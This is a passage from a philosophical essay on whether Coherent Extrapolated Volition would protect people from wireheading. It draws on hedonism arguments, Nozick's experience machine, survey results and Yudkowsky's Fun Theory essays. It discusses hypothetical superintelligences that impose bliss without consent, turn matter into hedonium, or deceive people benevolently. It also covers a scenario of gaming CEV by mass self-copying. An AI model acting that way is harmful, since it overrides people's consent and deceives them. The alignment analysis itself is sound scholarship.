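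Arbital proposes a different remedy for a selfish majority. The machine would separately extrapolate the people who contributed to the project and let them approve or reject what everyone's extrapolated volition had chosen. If they rejected it, the machine would repeat the calculation without the parts of people that, given unchecked power, would act alone and without concern for others. If they rejected the second result too, the machine would shut down. The repeated calculation would exclude a selfish hedonist who was ready to trample on the singer. A benevolent hedonist would probably stay in, because he cares about her and only disagrees with her about what is good for her. Her protection would then depend on the contributors rejecting both results.

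### Why there is no bill of rights

Christian Rovner, the reader who had objected to coercion, was troubled that nothing in CEV ruled out the 80/20 vote. One remedy would be for the programmers to give everyone a right not to be wired against their will, which no majority could remove. Yudkowsky answered that Rovner believed certain things were wrong whatever anyone thought of them, but that a machine could learn about rights only by asking people. A right that most of extrapolated humanity didn't recognise might lose the vote. He saw no way to prevent this that did not amount to "taking over the world". The most the programmers could do was appoint a Last Judge.

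Rovner protested that libertarians don't impose their will on others. Yudkowsky asked him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. Rovner thought he understood, but said it still felt uncomfortable.

Yudkowsky expected humanity to adopt a bill of rights after the starting procedure had run, perhaps one that bound every later system forever. He predicted that people would then say he should never have put those rights to a vote. But he thought that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He tested his choices by asking what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers to do if they were building a superintelligence and wanted to avoid ruining the future. He wouldn't want them to program their moral certainties into it, so he concluded that he shouldn't do that either.

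This is a good argument against a long list of rights, but a weaker one against a ban on wireheading people who refuse. Most outsiders would be glad if al-Qaeda's programmers included that ban, and al-Qaeda would presumably want it in an American machine, so it seems to pass Yudkowsky's test. A rule that denies a power to everyone, including the programmers, is also an odd thing to call taking over the world. Yudkowsky admits that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision by the programmers.

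His fear of error is harder to answer. A carelessly worded ban on altering brains without consent could stop a doctor from treating an unconscious patient. The programmers could let a large majority amend the ban, but to protect the singer they would have to require more than 80 per cent, which brings back the inertia he wanted to avoid. That inertia seems worth accepting to spare people permanent bliss they have refused.

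Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, defend fixed limits for AI more generally. They argue that even coherent human preferences often damage societies, so AI should pursue competence within constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that preferences can't override. Their honesty constraint would rule out a misleading sales pitch for the wire. Their lawfulness constraint offers less certain protection, because they judge the rule of law by whether rules apply predictably and uniformly, and a law requiring bliss for everyone could meet that standard. They also let the user's goal determine what counts as competent help, which could allow an AI to fulfil a well-informed request for a wire.

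### When the judge is horrified

If the Last Judge were horrified by a future in which billions of people lie still in bliss, Yudkowsky wouldn't let him conclude from this that the future is bad. Yudkowsky thinks something about any future after superintelligence is guaranteed to horrify us, because things will get better. He compares it to showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that.

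If good futures horrify people as reliably as bad ones, the judge can't use his horror to tell which kind he is seeing, so he has to look for other differences. The visitors from 1800 could have asked Americans in 2000 to explain themselves, and would have found them arguing with one another and still changing their laws. In the future the judge sees, nobody argues or changes anything. If the bliss is a mistake, nobody in it will ever find out, which is a better reason for him to answer 0 than his disgust.

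The judge should also ask how the extrapolation arrived at bliss. Yudkowsky could imagine handing the world to a volition he didn't understand, but he wanted an understandable reason to do it. *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, raises the possibility that highly intelligent minds tend to end up in one of a few stable states, and that a person's surroundings influence which one. If slightly different surroundings would have led humanity somewhere other than bliss, the judge has little reason to treat bliss as what humanity really wants.

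Yudkowsky wrote that saying no before the launch leaves humanity no worse off. But Hibbard pointed out that when a CEV machine declines to act, nothing stops other people from building a superintelligence by other methods. If careless builders were close behind, saying no could lead to extinction, and the judge might reasonably prefer a blissful humanity to none. Without that threat, he should stop a future of universal, irreversible bliss unless someone can give him a justification he understands.

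A mixed future is harder to judge. Suppose millions of people have chosen wireheading, while everyone else still lives an ordinary life, votes, and could change the rules tomorrow. His horror at the wireheaded people might be as poor a guide as the abolitionists' horror at interracial marriage. He also can't reject the wireheading without rejecting everything else in that future, so he should probably answer 1.

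## Whether idealized people would still choose maximal pleasure

The restraints on CEV matter most if extrapolated people turn out to want universal bliss. Yudkowsky left it to the machine to find out whether they would, which creates the main loophole in CEV as a safeguard against wireheading:

1. CEV stops a machine from maximizing pleasure only if people who knew more and thought faster would reject that outcome.
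2. There are arguments that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and people who knew more and thought faster might find them convincing.
3. If they did, and if they wanted what they now believed to be good, CEV could deliver maximal pleasure to everyone.

This could happen without any fault in the machine, which would understand what people meant and do exactly what its goal required.

### Why better-informed people might accept

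The philosopher Neil Sinhababu's argument for hedonism suits CEV unusually well because it requires people to check where their moral beliefs come from, which extrapolated people would presumably do anyway. *The epistemic argument for hedonism* (Sinhababu, 2024) begins with moral disagreement. Near the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors, and this is a minor event in the poem's happy ending. People have disagreed just as deeply about slavery, genocide and the treatment of animals. Sinhababu assumes that moral facts are objective, so at least one side of each disagreement is wrong and moral error has been common throughout history. He concludes that the mental processes behind most moral beliefs are unreliable, and that people should give up the beliefs that come from them.

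In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu (2022) thinks one belief survives, that pleasure is good. In his view, someone who attends to a pleasure notices that it is good, just as someone who attends to her experience of looking at a lemon notices that it is bright. He occasionally doubts this, but eating or drinking something tasty convinces him again. This kind of inward attention is reliable about ordinary matters, such as whether a sound is loud. Sinhababu compares extending it to morality with Galileo's turning a telescope that worked on earth towards Jupiter.

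Evolution gives him a second reason to trust it. Creatures that couldn't tell what they were experiencing would have misjudged their surroundings and died, whereas sharing the moral errors of one's neighbours can help one get along with them. He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing, though he doesn't rule out others.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend hedonism with a related argument in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). They argue that many moral intuitions, such as special concern for one's own kin, are poor evidence because of how evolution explains them. Evolution does not so easily explain the thought that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's, which they think people grasp by reason. Singer had argued for most of his career that what matters is satisfying people's preferences, so he is at least one careful thinker who moved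 towards hedonism after long reflection.

Hedonists also need to explain why artificial pleasure repels so many people. One reason may be attachment to the life one already has, which later surveys have tried to measure. Another may be a failure of imagination. Carlsmith is not a hedonist, but in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022) he says he thinks casual scorn for hedonium is foolish. He writes that anyone who could feel such pleasure would find it "oceanic, titanic, breathtaking", and nothing like a drugged rat twitching in a laboratory. Sinhababu adds that disgust or guilt can make people condemn a pleasure that is good in itself, as when someone raised to be ashamed of sex thinks sexual pleasure is bad.

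The extrapolated singer would know all this about her own disgust at the wire. A hedonist could ask the machine to reduce that disgust in its model of her, as it reduced Fred's hatred. Her own ideals would have to favour the change, but someone who wants to be free of prejudice might well agree to it.

### Why they might still refuse

Carlsmith accepts that people may know their own pleasures in a uniquely direct way, but he denies that this tells them what is good. He imagines a nihilist, who thinks that nothing is good or bad, agreeing that pleasure feels good and that she can't be mistaken about the feeling. She can still ask why anyone ought to promote it. If goodness is outside the natural world, introspection doesn't reveal it, because feelings are part of the natural world. If goodness is part of the natural world, someone first has to explain why the word "good" refers to pleasure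 rather than something else, and introspection doesn't explain that.

Sinhababu's explanation is that good things are those that ought to please everyone, which means that feelings such as hope are accurate about them. Different things cause hope in different cultures, so he thinks hope can be accurate for everyone only if it resembles its object, as sympathetic sadness is accurate when a friend is sad. Since hope is pleasant, he concludes that its proper object is pleasure. This step seems much weaker than the argument from disagreement. When the singer hopes that her choir will survive the winter, her hope is about the choir, and it's hard to see why she is mistaken just because a choir is not a feeling.

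Carlsmith contrasts the hedonist's intuition with a rival one. Phoebe is a physicist with a loving family and a theory that may win her a Nobel Prize. She has signed a notarized refusal ever to enter an experience machine, philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined device that gives people whatever experiences they like while they float in a tank. Her neighbour Allan, a convinced hedonist, drugs her and puts her in one, where she has somewhat more pleasure, but her family is simulated and her theories of physics are false. An android takes her place at home so that her real family never notices. A witness across the street thinks Allan has done wrong, however much pleasure he has created, because Phoebe had refused to enter the machine.

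A hedonist can try to explain this reaction away too, and Carlsmith doesn't claim to have shown that the attempt fails. He argues that the hedonist's intuition has no better standing than the witness's. An extrapolated humanity that agreed with the witness might conclude that pleasure is very good and still refuse to force it on anybody.

Muehlhauser and Helm count people's recoil from worlds of maximal pleasure as evidence that people also value other things. Sinhababu has an explanation for the recoil, so it is weak evidence against his view of what is good. It is better evidence about what people want, which is what CEV is concerned with. Sinhababu's argument undermines moral beliefs, but the singer's love of singing isn't a belief. It can't be false, and learning that it has an evolutionary history gives her no obvious reason to drop it.

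The third step of the loophole is therefore less secure than it looks. Even a sound proof of hedonism would lead CEV to bliss only if people wanted to do what is good more than they wanted everything they would have to give up. Some people would, and more might after reflection. But because Sinhababu says only "probably", even they should hesitate before making an irreversible choice.

### One galaxy in a hundred billion

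Someone convinced by Sinhababu would want more than to wirehead herself. He holds that equal pleasures are equally good whoever has them, and human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. She would therefore have reason to want as much matter as possible, including her friends' bodies, turned into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered the possibility that a superintelligence would convert everything, including people, into hedonium. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains when a machine would do this without being asked. There would have to be an objectively correct morality (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent machine would have to be able to discover it, and the discovery would have to compel the machine to act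 on it. That morality would also have to be to maximize pleasure. Häggström doubts that these conditions hold.

If the correct morality is to maximize pleasure but machines don't automatically obey it, the builders have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which a hedonist would give up about one galaxy in a hundred billion. The accessible universe would become hedonium except for "a small preserve, say the Milky Way", where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years.

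This might also be a good settlement for an extrapolated humanity divided over pleasure. Hedonists would get nearly everything they wanted, and the singer would keep her choir. It works less well for a benevolent hedonist who wants bliss for the singer in particular, because pleasure in a distant galaxy does nothing for her. People who think the rest of the universe should contain more than bliss might also object.

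### Knowing what bliss is like

In Yudkowsky's examples, knowing more mostly means knowing facts, such as which box holds the diamond. But whether to accept bliss seems to depend on knowing what the experience is like, and philosophers had found problems with this kind of knowledge before anyone applied it to superintelligence.

In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully and vividly informed version of her would want her to want. Philosophers call this version an ideal advisor. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel objected that the advisor would need first-hand experience of every life she compared, and that no mind could hold all of it. For example, she would have to know what it is like to be an Amish woman who has no idea what other lives are possible, which is hard for someone who remembers those other lives. She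 could live each life with amnesia and recover the memories later, but it isn't clear that she would then judge all the lives fairly. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati added that so much experience could change the advisor's character and concerns until the original person had little reason to accept her advice.

The difficulty is acute for bliss. If the extrapolated singer has never felt it, a hedonist can complain that she is refusing something she doesn't understand. If she has felt it, the experience may have distorted her judgement as a drug would. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) gives a version of this acquaintance problem in which the experience is harder to dismiss as drug-like. He imagines that people who spend time in bliss machines routinely come to regard that time as the highest good. Their brains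 get very strong reward signals, but of the same kind that they get from travel, fine food and romantic love. A woman who cares more about other things learns that the machine would change her mind too. Carlsmith asks whether it would show her something she had been missing or give her an addiction that she endorsed, and he isn't sure there is an answer.

Weakening her cravings in the machine's model might change nothing here, because she really enjoyed the experience and has formed a judgement about it.

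Carlsmith considers another test, which he discussed with Carl Shulman. A process of persuasion is suspicious if it would have worked whatever its message was. Extreme bliss probably fails this test, since a machine could attach it to counting ceiling tiles and make that seem like the meaning of life. But much ordinary affection fails as well. People become attached to the town and the family they happen to grow up with, and the singer would presumably have loved a different choir had she joined one. A test strict enough to disqualify bliss could therefore also disqualify her love of her choir, which is her reason for refusing bliss.

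In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson asked whether CEV inherits these objections. They thought some versions might escape them, because CEV is a method for finding out what to do rather than a definition of what is good, so it doesn't need one perfect advisor who has lived every life. It could instead use something like Bostrom's parliament, in which many differently informed versions of the singer, some of whom have tried bliss, bargain with one another. Somebody would still have to decide how many seats to give the versions who have tried it.

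### Two orders, two answers

Suppose the machine makes two predictions of how the singer would develop over fifty years. Both include the same books, the same friends and the same month of extreme bliss.

In one, she experiences the bliss first, and afterward she thinks that nothing in her life has come close to it. When she reads Sinhababu, his claim that introspection reveals the goodness of pleasure seems obvious to her, and when she reads about Phoebe, she thinks Phoebe doesn't know what she is refusing. Rehearsals bore her, and at the end of the fifty years she asks for the wire.

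In the other, the bliss comes last. By then she has sung for decades, argued with hedonists and decided that she wants her happiness to be about something. She has also left herself a note to distrust any sudden conversion. The month is just as wonderful and it shakes her, but she reads the note and goes back to the choir.

The two singers have read and felt the same things in different orders, and each approves of her own order. The first is glad she had the crucial evidence before her prejudices hardened, while the second is glad she settled her values before anything could overwhelm them. We therefore can't choose between them by giving them more information.

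Carlsmith argues that no neutral standard settles how to idealize a person's values. Full information may be the most natural standard, but people can absorb it in different orders, and it doesn't specify how to weigh a simple principle against a persistent intuition. A being with full information might also be very alien. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors for reasons he can't understand. He also asks if an owner deciding whether to put down a dog should consult a galaxy-brained version of the dog.

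The machine could instead use the procedure that the singer herself prefers. CEV does something like this when it extrapolates people as they wish to be extrapolated. But she may have no settled preference, or one that depends on what she read recently. Critics on internet forums have made a similar complaint about wisdom, because one person would send her to a class on rationality and another would send her to church. Her preference about procedures could also be mistaken, and if it determines the procedure, there is no way to correct it.

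Choosing an idealization procedure by asking which one a person would prefer once idealized is circular. Carlsmith compares it to choosing a voting system by a vote held under the best voting system. Many procedures would also produce people who approve of them. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips, for example, might describe the brainwashing as "seeing the light".

He thinks idealization may still be useful. Different procedures might converge, and even if they don't, most of his idealized selves would probably agree on a good deal, and he might be wise to trust them over his present self. He thinks few of them would want to fill the world with helium or eat as many bricks as possible. It is less clear that they would reject maximal pleasure, because some thoughtful people already regard pleasure as the only good, and others might come to agree once they had tried it.

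Under CEV, an answer that depends on the order counts as spread, so the machine should keep her options open. Yudkowsky adds that when spread and muddle are too large, a young AI must not guess, but should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. This is probably the best answer to the problem of the two singers, but it works only if the machine tries both orders. A machine that always started with bliss might find almost no spread and report with great confidence that everyone wants the wire.

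### Too little agreement, or too many voters

Extrapolated people might also disagree with one another. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help it discover. It discusses a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist accept each other's rational arguments and find that they share a coherent extrapolated volition. The paper objects that no single way of reasoning is correct in everyone's view, and that people keep the particular moralities of their own cultures. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint, and aims to support many people and institutions in pursuing different goals.

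*Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) answers part of this objection. A goal can be compatible with human values without requiring or producing agreement on every issue. If people still disagreed about pleasure, that would just be a reason for the machine not to impose it.

A less reassuring possibility is that people go on disagreeing about God, freedom, beauty and justice, but almost all agree that pleasure is good. A machine that acted only on shared values might then have little else to act on. But agreeing that pleasure is good does not mean agreeing that nothing else is. Most of these people would strongly oppose giving up the other things they value, and under Yudkowsky's definition strong opposition reduces coherence. A crude version of CEV that simply looked for the most widely shared value would miss this opposition.

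Wei Dai pointed out in *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010) that people could also change who gets counted. In his story, Dr. Evil learns that a CEV will start in a week. He can't build a rival machine in time, so he copies his mind into a computer a trillion times, which leaves the rest of humanity with less than 1 per cent of the weight. In case identical copies count as one person, he gives each a unique experience. The copies are still similar enough to compress into the storage he has.

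A determined hedonist could also fill the storage with copies of herself, or with new minds that want only bliss. Restricting CEV to people who already exist doesn't help, because the copies would exist before it starts. The programmers could count only people who were alive on some date before copying was possible, or divide one person's vote among all her copies. Either rule would stop Dr. Evil, but the first excludes everyone born later, and the second gives too little weight to a copy who has lived a separate life for decades. By choosing a rule, the programmers would also decide part of the outcome themselves.

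### "Volitional all the way down"

Kazeev and Phan call CEV "volitional all the way down", because its standard of correctness at every level is what humanity would want. If a CEV machine concluded that idealized people endorsed some benevolent deception, it would deceive people. Their example is comforting illusions, such as an inflated view of one's own abilities, which can keep people motivated and happy. The fixed limits they propose would forbid the machine to create such illusions, regardless of anyone's extrapolated wishes.

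The same criticism applies to pleasure. If idealized people endorsed universal bliss, CEV would contain no independent standard for the machine to judge them wrong. An honesty rule might at least save Phoebe, whose tank works by making her believe her simulated family is real.

Yudkowsky's objection to a built-in bill of rights also applies to fixed limits, since the programmers would impose them. Kazeev and Phan have an answer for the limits they chose, because accuracy can be checked against the world and honesty against what the system represents as true. A limit on pleasure is harder to defend, because no comparable measurement would show whether a life of uninterrupted bliss had left out anything that mattered.

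## Valuing more than pleasant feelings

The futurist Greg Stock once told Yudkowsky that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible, but said he wouldn't take them. Stock replied that they would be so much more fun that real research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky said that was possible too, so he would make sure never to take them.

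He tells this story in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, a 2007 essay that was a precursor to Fun Theory. He argues that people value many things for their own sake, including some facts about the world outside their heads. If he is right, a machine can't give people everything they value just by stimulating their brains.

### Wanting the discovery as well as the joy

Nearly everything people choose brings them some happiness. Yudkowsky thinks that inferring from this that they want only happiness confuses one result of an action with the whole reason for it. To reduce all value to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only result people care about, not just that it is always one of them or even the most important.

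He adds that someone who acted only for happiness could hardly care about other people except as a source of warm feelings. This objection is weak against a hedonist like Sinhababu, who thinks everyone's pleasure counts equally.

The pill example is a better argument because it separates an end from the usual means to it. Someone who wants an umbrella only to stay dry has no use for it indoors. Similarly, if Yudkowsky wanted to make discoveries only for the joy they bring, he would lose interest once he had the pills. He would still want to make them, so joy is not his only reason.

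He doesn't think discoveries are valuable without anyone to enjoy them, either. He sees no value in a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody will ever look. He thinks full value requires both a genuine discovery and a person who enjoys it.

The same goes for love and freedom. It would disturb him if people retreated into simulations and fell in love with "mindless wallpaper", even if they never found out. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), one of the Fun Theory essays, he states the general principle that people may have preferences about external states of affairs as well as about their own minds. Someone can want to steer her own life rather than just believe that she does, and to have a love affair with another conscious being rather than a puppet that fools her. He is discussing an AI that might hide how reliably it will rescue people so that they keep making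 an effort. Even if the deception worked perfectly, it would violate the wishes of people who don't want to be fooled.

### A machine that knows ten values out of 245

The 2004 essay on CEV contains a rough mathematical version of the worry. Yudkowsky is arguing against programmers who want to give a machine ten great moral principles. He imagines human values as a utility function of outcomes, U(x), which is the sum of many components, U1(x), U2(x) and so on up to U245(x), each standing for a different human drive. (He grants that human minds don't really run on utility functions.)

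Suppose the programmers copy the first ten components into the machine. The copies, V1 to V10, won't match the originals exactly, so people will disagree with some of what the machine does. Yudkowsky considers this a minor problem compared with the machine's complete disregard for U11 to U245. The machine might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty, as the robots do in the story *With Folded Hands*.

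A machine built to maximise pleasure has one component instead of ten. To see what it would do, suppose the choir singer has 100 waking hours a week and cares about four things: pure pleasure, her friends, singing, and running her own affairs. Let the value of each be the square root of the hours it gets, so that the first few hours matter most:

U = √pleasure + √friends + √singing + √own affairs

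Her best week gives 25 hours to each, for a score of 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20. A machine that counts only the first term, pleasure, will change this. If it moves one hour from her friends to pleasure, the pleasure term rises by 0.099 and the friends term falls by 0.101. She is slightly worse off, but the machine's score has gone up, so it moves another hour. Her net loss grows with each hour moved. Her last hour with friends is worth 1 to her and may add only 0.05 to the pleasure term, but the machine moves it anyway because it counts her loss as zero.

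| What the machine counts | Weekly hours (pleasure / friends / singing / own affairs) | Her score if values add | Her score if values multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four, correctly weighted | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 20 | 625 |
| All four, with the last three at half weight | 57 / 14 / 14 / 14 | 18.9 | 408 |
| Pleasure and friends | 50 / 50 / 0 / 0 | 14.1 | 0 |
| Pleasure only | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 10 | 0 |

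In this example, giving three of her values half their proper weight lowers her additive score by about 5 per cent, while leaving them out lowers it by half. Even a machine that valued only pleasure would have some reason to keep her friends, because they bring her pleasure. But it would lose that reason once something else produced more pleasure per hour, as stimulating her brain with a wire would.

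Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009), that losing a single value could leave the future worthless. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it replays one perfect experience until the end of time. A second mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend when it has done none of these things, and so has become "its own experience machine". A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them.

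A sum can't produce this result, since losing one term out of 245 leaves the other 244. Values would have to combine more like a product, as in the last column of the table, where a single zero makes the total zero. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but his view that discovery needs both the fact and the joy is roughly multiplicative. He also claims only that some losses would have this result, not that all would. This is easiest to accept for consciousness and less obvious for contact with reality, because a world of people delighted by false discoveries could be much worse than ours and still be worth something.

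### What Nozick's machine is supposed to prove

In Carlsmith's example, a neighbour forces Phoebe into an experience machine. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) presents readers with the choice of entering one voluntarily. They could choose their experiences from a large library, two years' worth at a time, and while inside would believe that it was all real. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need to stay out to look after them. In a 1989 version, the choice is for life.

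Nozick expected people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, even though there seems to be no reason to refuse if all that matters is how life feels from the inside. He gave three reasons. We want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. Many people also want contact with a reality deeper than anything humans can construct.

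Nozick then imagined two more machines to address objections to the experience machine. A "transformation machine" could first turn you into the person you want to be, and a "result machine" could bring about in the world whatever your efforts would have achieved. He still found the machines disturbing because they live our lives for us.

In his 1989 text, he also asks what parents would wish for their children. Few would want a child's happiness to rest on deceptions she never detects, such as critics who only pretend to admire her work and children of her own who secretly detest her. He also thought most people would give up some total happiness for a life that gets better over time instead of worse.

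The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that even a common preference for reality doesn't strictly prove that reality is good for people. At most, the best explanation for the preference is that reality is good for them. CEV needs only the preference itself, and researchers have tried to find out how common it is.

### Asking people whether they would plug in

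In August 2012, Dan Weijers surveyed students in four first-year marketing and philosophy classes. According to *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), 66 of the 79 students who got Nozick's original question (84 per cent) preferred reality to the machine. But about a third of them gave reasons that the thought experiment had ruled out, such as the risk that the machine would malfunction.

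Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the question in 2010 by asking students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and to choose whether to leave it. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) reports that 87 per cent preferred to stay if their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent did if they were really a millionaire in Monaco. De Brigard gave each version to only 24 students.

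The prison result doesn't reveal much, since almost anyone would avoid prison. The Monaco result is more interesting because half the students turned down a life that was both real and very pleasant. De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, and suggested that the same bias explains why people refuse Nozick's machine.

Basil Smith objected that leaving the simulation also means losing everyone you know. He surveyed a more varied sample from two countries, stressing that participants would have to start life over in reality, and 71 per cent chose to stay in the simulation. Attachment to particular people is not obviously irrational, even if those people turn out to be simulated.

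Weijers tried to remove the bias with a story about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and won't remember choosing. Of 77 students, 54.5 per cent said the machine would be best for him, compared with 16 per cent who would enter Nozick's machine.

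Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, divides this gap of about 40 percentage points into three parts: 16 points from removing distractions from Nozick's story, 12 from choosing for a stranger, and 12 from balancing the status quo. He tentatively attributes about 25 points to status quo bias, which seems to include the effect of choosing for a stranger. That estimate may be too high. Löhr, in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019), notes that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it. Bias could explain this, but so could the fact that people know what they would be giving up but know nothing about the stranger's friends or plans.

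Status quo bias also can't explain why 45 per cent chose reality for Boris, even though the story described life in the machine as vastly more enjoyable. A consistent hedonist would have sent him back to the machine.

Rowland made the two lives equally happy and put the choice to 81 people recruited online. Of these, 73 (90 per cent) chose reality for Boris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because nobody could answer that the lives were equally good. Rowland's defence is convincing. People who saw no difference should have split about evenly, and only one of the 73 gave indifference as the explanation. A more serious limitation is that Boris gave up no pleasure by choosing reality in this version, so anyone with the slightest suspicion that reality matters would choose it. The result therefore doesn't show how much pleasure people would give up for reality,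 as they would have to if they refused a superintelligence's offer of bliss.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven's results are less comforting. They found that 29 per cent of people would accept a briefly described experience machine, but 53 per cent would accept a pill that changes how they feel without changing what they perceive. The singer could take this pill and still see that her choir was real. In that respect, the pill is closer to wireheading than Nozick's machine is.

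In Weijers's newer surveys of Americans recruited online, 42 per cent of 140 people thought it best for themselves to enter a permanent machine. This rose to 68 per cent in a second group of 101, whom he told that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and were out of reach. Apparently much of what people value in reality is the other people in it. Voluntary wireheading could therefore spread, because each person who chose it would give their friends and family one less reason to stay.

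In the first of these surveys, people who had recently felt depressed were more likely to accept the machine, though Weijers warns that he tested many variables without correcting for the number of tests.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that cognitive biases help explain people's reluctance to plug into an experience machine. He also points to Second Life, an online virtual world where users find meaning and fulfilment. But most of the people they meet there are real, so Second Life is weak evidence that users would be content with simulated people.

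### What a hedonist can reply

Hedonists can accept that people pursue friendship, art and freedom, but explain all three as means to pleasure. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2007 essay made a simple version of this argument, saying that if someone values a thing that others don't, valuing it must make him happy. The commenter admitted that this makes happiness the final goal by convention rather than by evidence. Happiness defined this broadly can't be used to predict whether anyone would take Stock's pills.

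The philosopher Matthew Silverstein offers a more substantial version, arguing that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to stay out of the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people who refuse the machine are knowingly choosing less pleasure, so Silverstein must assume they have an unconscious motive that nobody has demonstrated. It accepts the weaker claim that some people refuse because the thought of plugging in upsets them now, much as others avoid the dentist.

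Even if Silverstein is right about where desires come from, a desire can persist after its original cause is gone. Someone who joins a choir to meet people may keep singing long after she has met them.

Another objection is that complicated wants don't guarantee a complicated future. Rowland thinks many people value reality but value pleasure more, and so would trade a real life for a much more pleasant simulated one. In the singer's example, if pleasure counted ten times as much for her as each of the other three things, her best week would have 97 hours of pleasure and about one hour of each of the others. The machine would have understood all four of her values and still put her on the wire nearly all the time. A superintelligence that could make pleasure ever more intense might give it an even larger share.

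This depends on whether pleasure can make up for the loss of other things. If her values multiply together, counting pleasure ten times over doesn't change the best split, which is still 25 hours of each. The surveys don't show whether people's values work this way. But some people kept Boris in reality even though this meant giving up a lot of pleasure, so at least for them, a large gain in pleasure doesn't make up for losing touch with reality.

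The same uncertainty limits the protection against imposed wireheading. Unlike a machine that values only pleasure, one that also gives weight to the singer's wish to run her own affairs has a reason not to wirehead her by force. But her wish is one value among several, and enough bliss could outweigh it. She is sure to be safe only if no amount of pleasure can make up for her loss of control, or if a separate rule requires her consent.

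Giving weight to people's preferences as well as their feelings is a weaker safeguard when people choose wireheading for themselves. A preference for singing in a real choir gives someone a reason to refuse wireheading, but gives no such reason to a neighbour who wants only pleasant feelings. If getting what they want is what is good for people, the neighbour may be better off wireheading. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) accordingly questions the usual assumption that Nozick's machine is a problem only for hedonists.

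### Changing the preference instead of the world

A machine could also edit the singer's preferences about the outside world until she cared only about pleasure. She would then give her week of 100 hours on the wire 10 points out of 10, whereas before the edit she would have given it 10 out of 20.

Yudkowsky wants the machine to judge a change by the values people held before it. He wouldn't enter a simulation even if a pill could make him forget he had done so, because he judges that future by his present values and doesn't want it. In *Free to Optimize*, a speaker in an imagined argument insists, "My utility function is not up for grabs." A machine that judged by her existing values, like one that followed CEV, would have no reason to alter them. If some other machine did, the damage might be permanent because, as Yudkowsky warns in *Value is Fragile*, nobody would be left who wanted to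 restore a lost value.

But a machine that held her to her present values forever would also have to ignore ordinary changes in those values, such as losing interest in choral music at sixty and taking up astronomy. Yudkowsky doesn't want to stay the same person forever. He would rather improve people's surroundings first and change people slowly.

Nozick's later text suggests a different defence. He argues that we desire a connection to reality because it is important, and that it would be important even if we didn't desire it. On that view, the singer would lose something valuable even if the machine had erased her wish for it, and so would the neighbour who sincerely wants the wire. But to act on this view, a machine would need a standard of what is good for people that doesn't depend on what they want, and its builders would have to decide when it could use that standard to overrule people's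 wishes.

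## Requiring novelty and challenge

Under such a standard, a life that perfectly suits the person living it could still be flawed. Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, has such a life. He is a human mind running on a computer, and he carves table legs. He has made 162,329 so far and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. His passion comes from his "exoself", software outside his mind that gives him a new vocation at random intervals. In earlier vocations, he proved new results in group theory, wrote more than 300 comic operas, and studied the human brain for 67 years.

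Yudkowsky quotes the passage in *Complex Novelty*, one of the Fun Theory essays, and calls it "utterly horrifying". He could see himself carving one table leg if it taught him something. But Peer's latest leg taught him nothing he hadn't already learned from the others, and Yudkowsky thinks a mind that changes so little is scarcely experiencing time. He argues that someone who rewrites himself to love table legs might as well rewrite himself to love tic-tac-toe, or to lie on a pillow as a limbless, eyeless blob having fantastic orgasms.

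Yudkowsky thinks a good life needs a steady supply of things worth learning. One pleasure repeated forever doesn't meet this standard because a person learns nothing new from it after the first hour. The standard therefore counts against imposed, chosen and altered-want wireheading alike. But it only ranks some lives as better than others, so a machine that accepted it would still need another rule to determine whether it may refuse the choir singer a wire.

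### Whether the supply runs out

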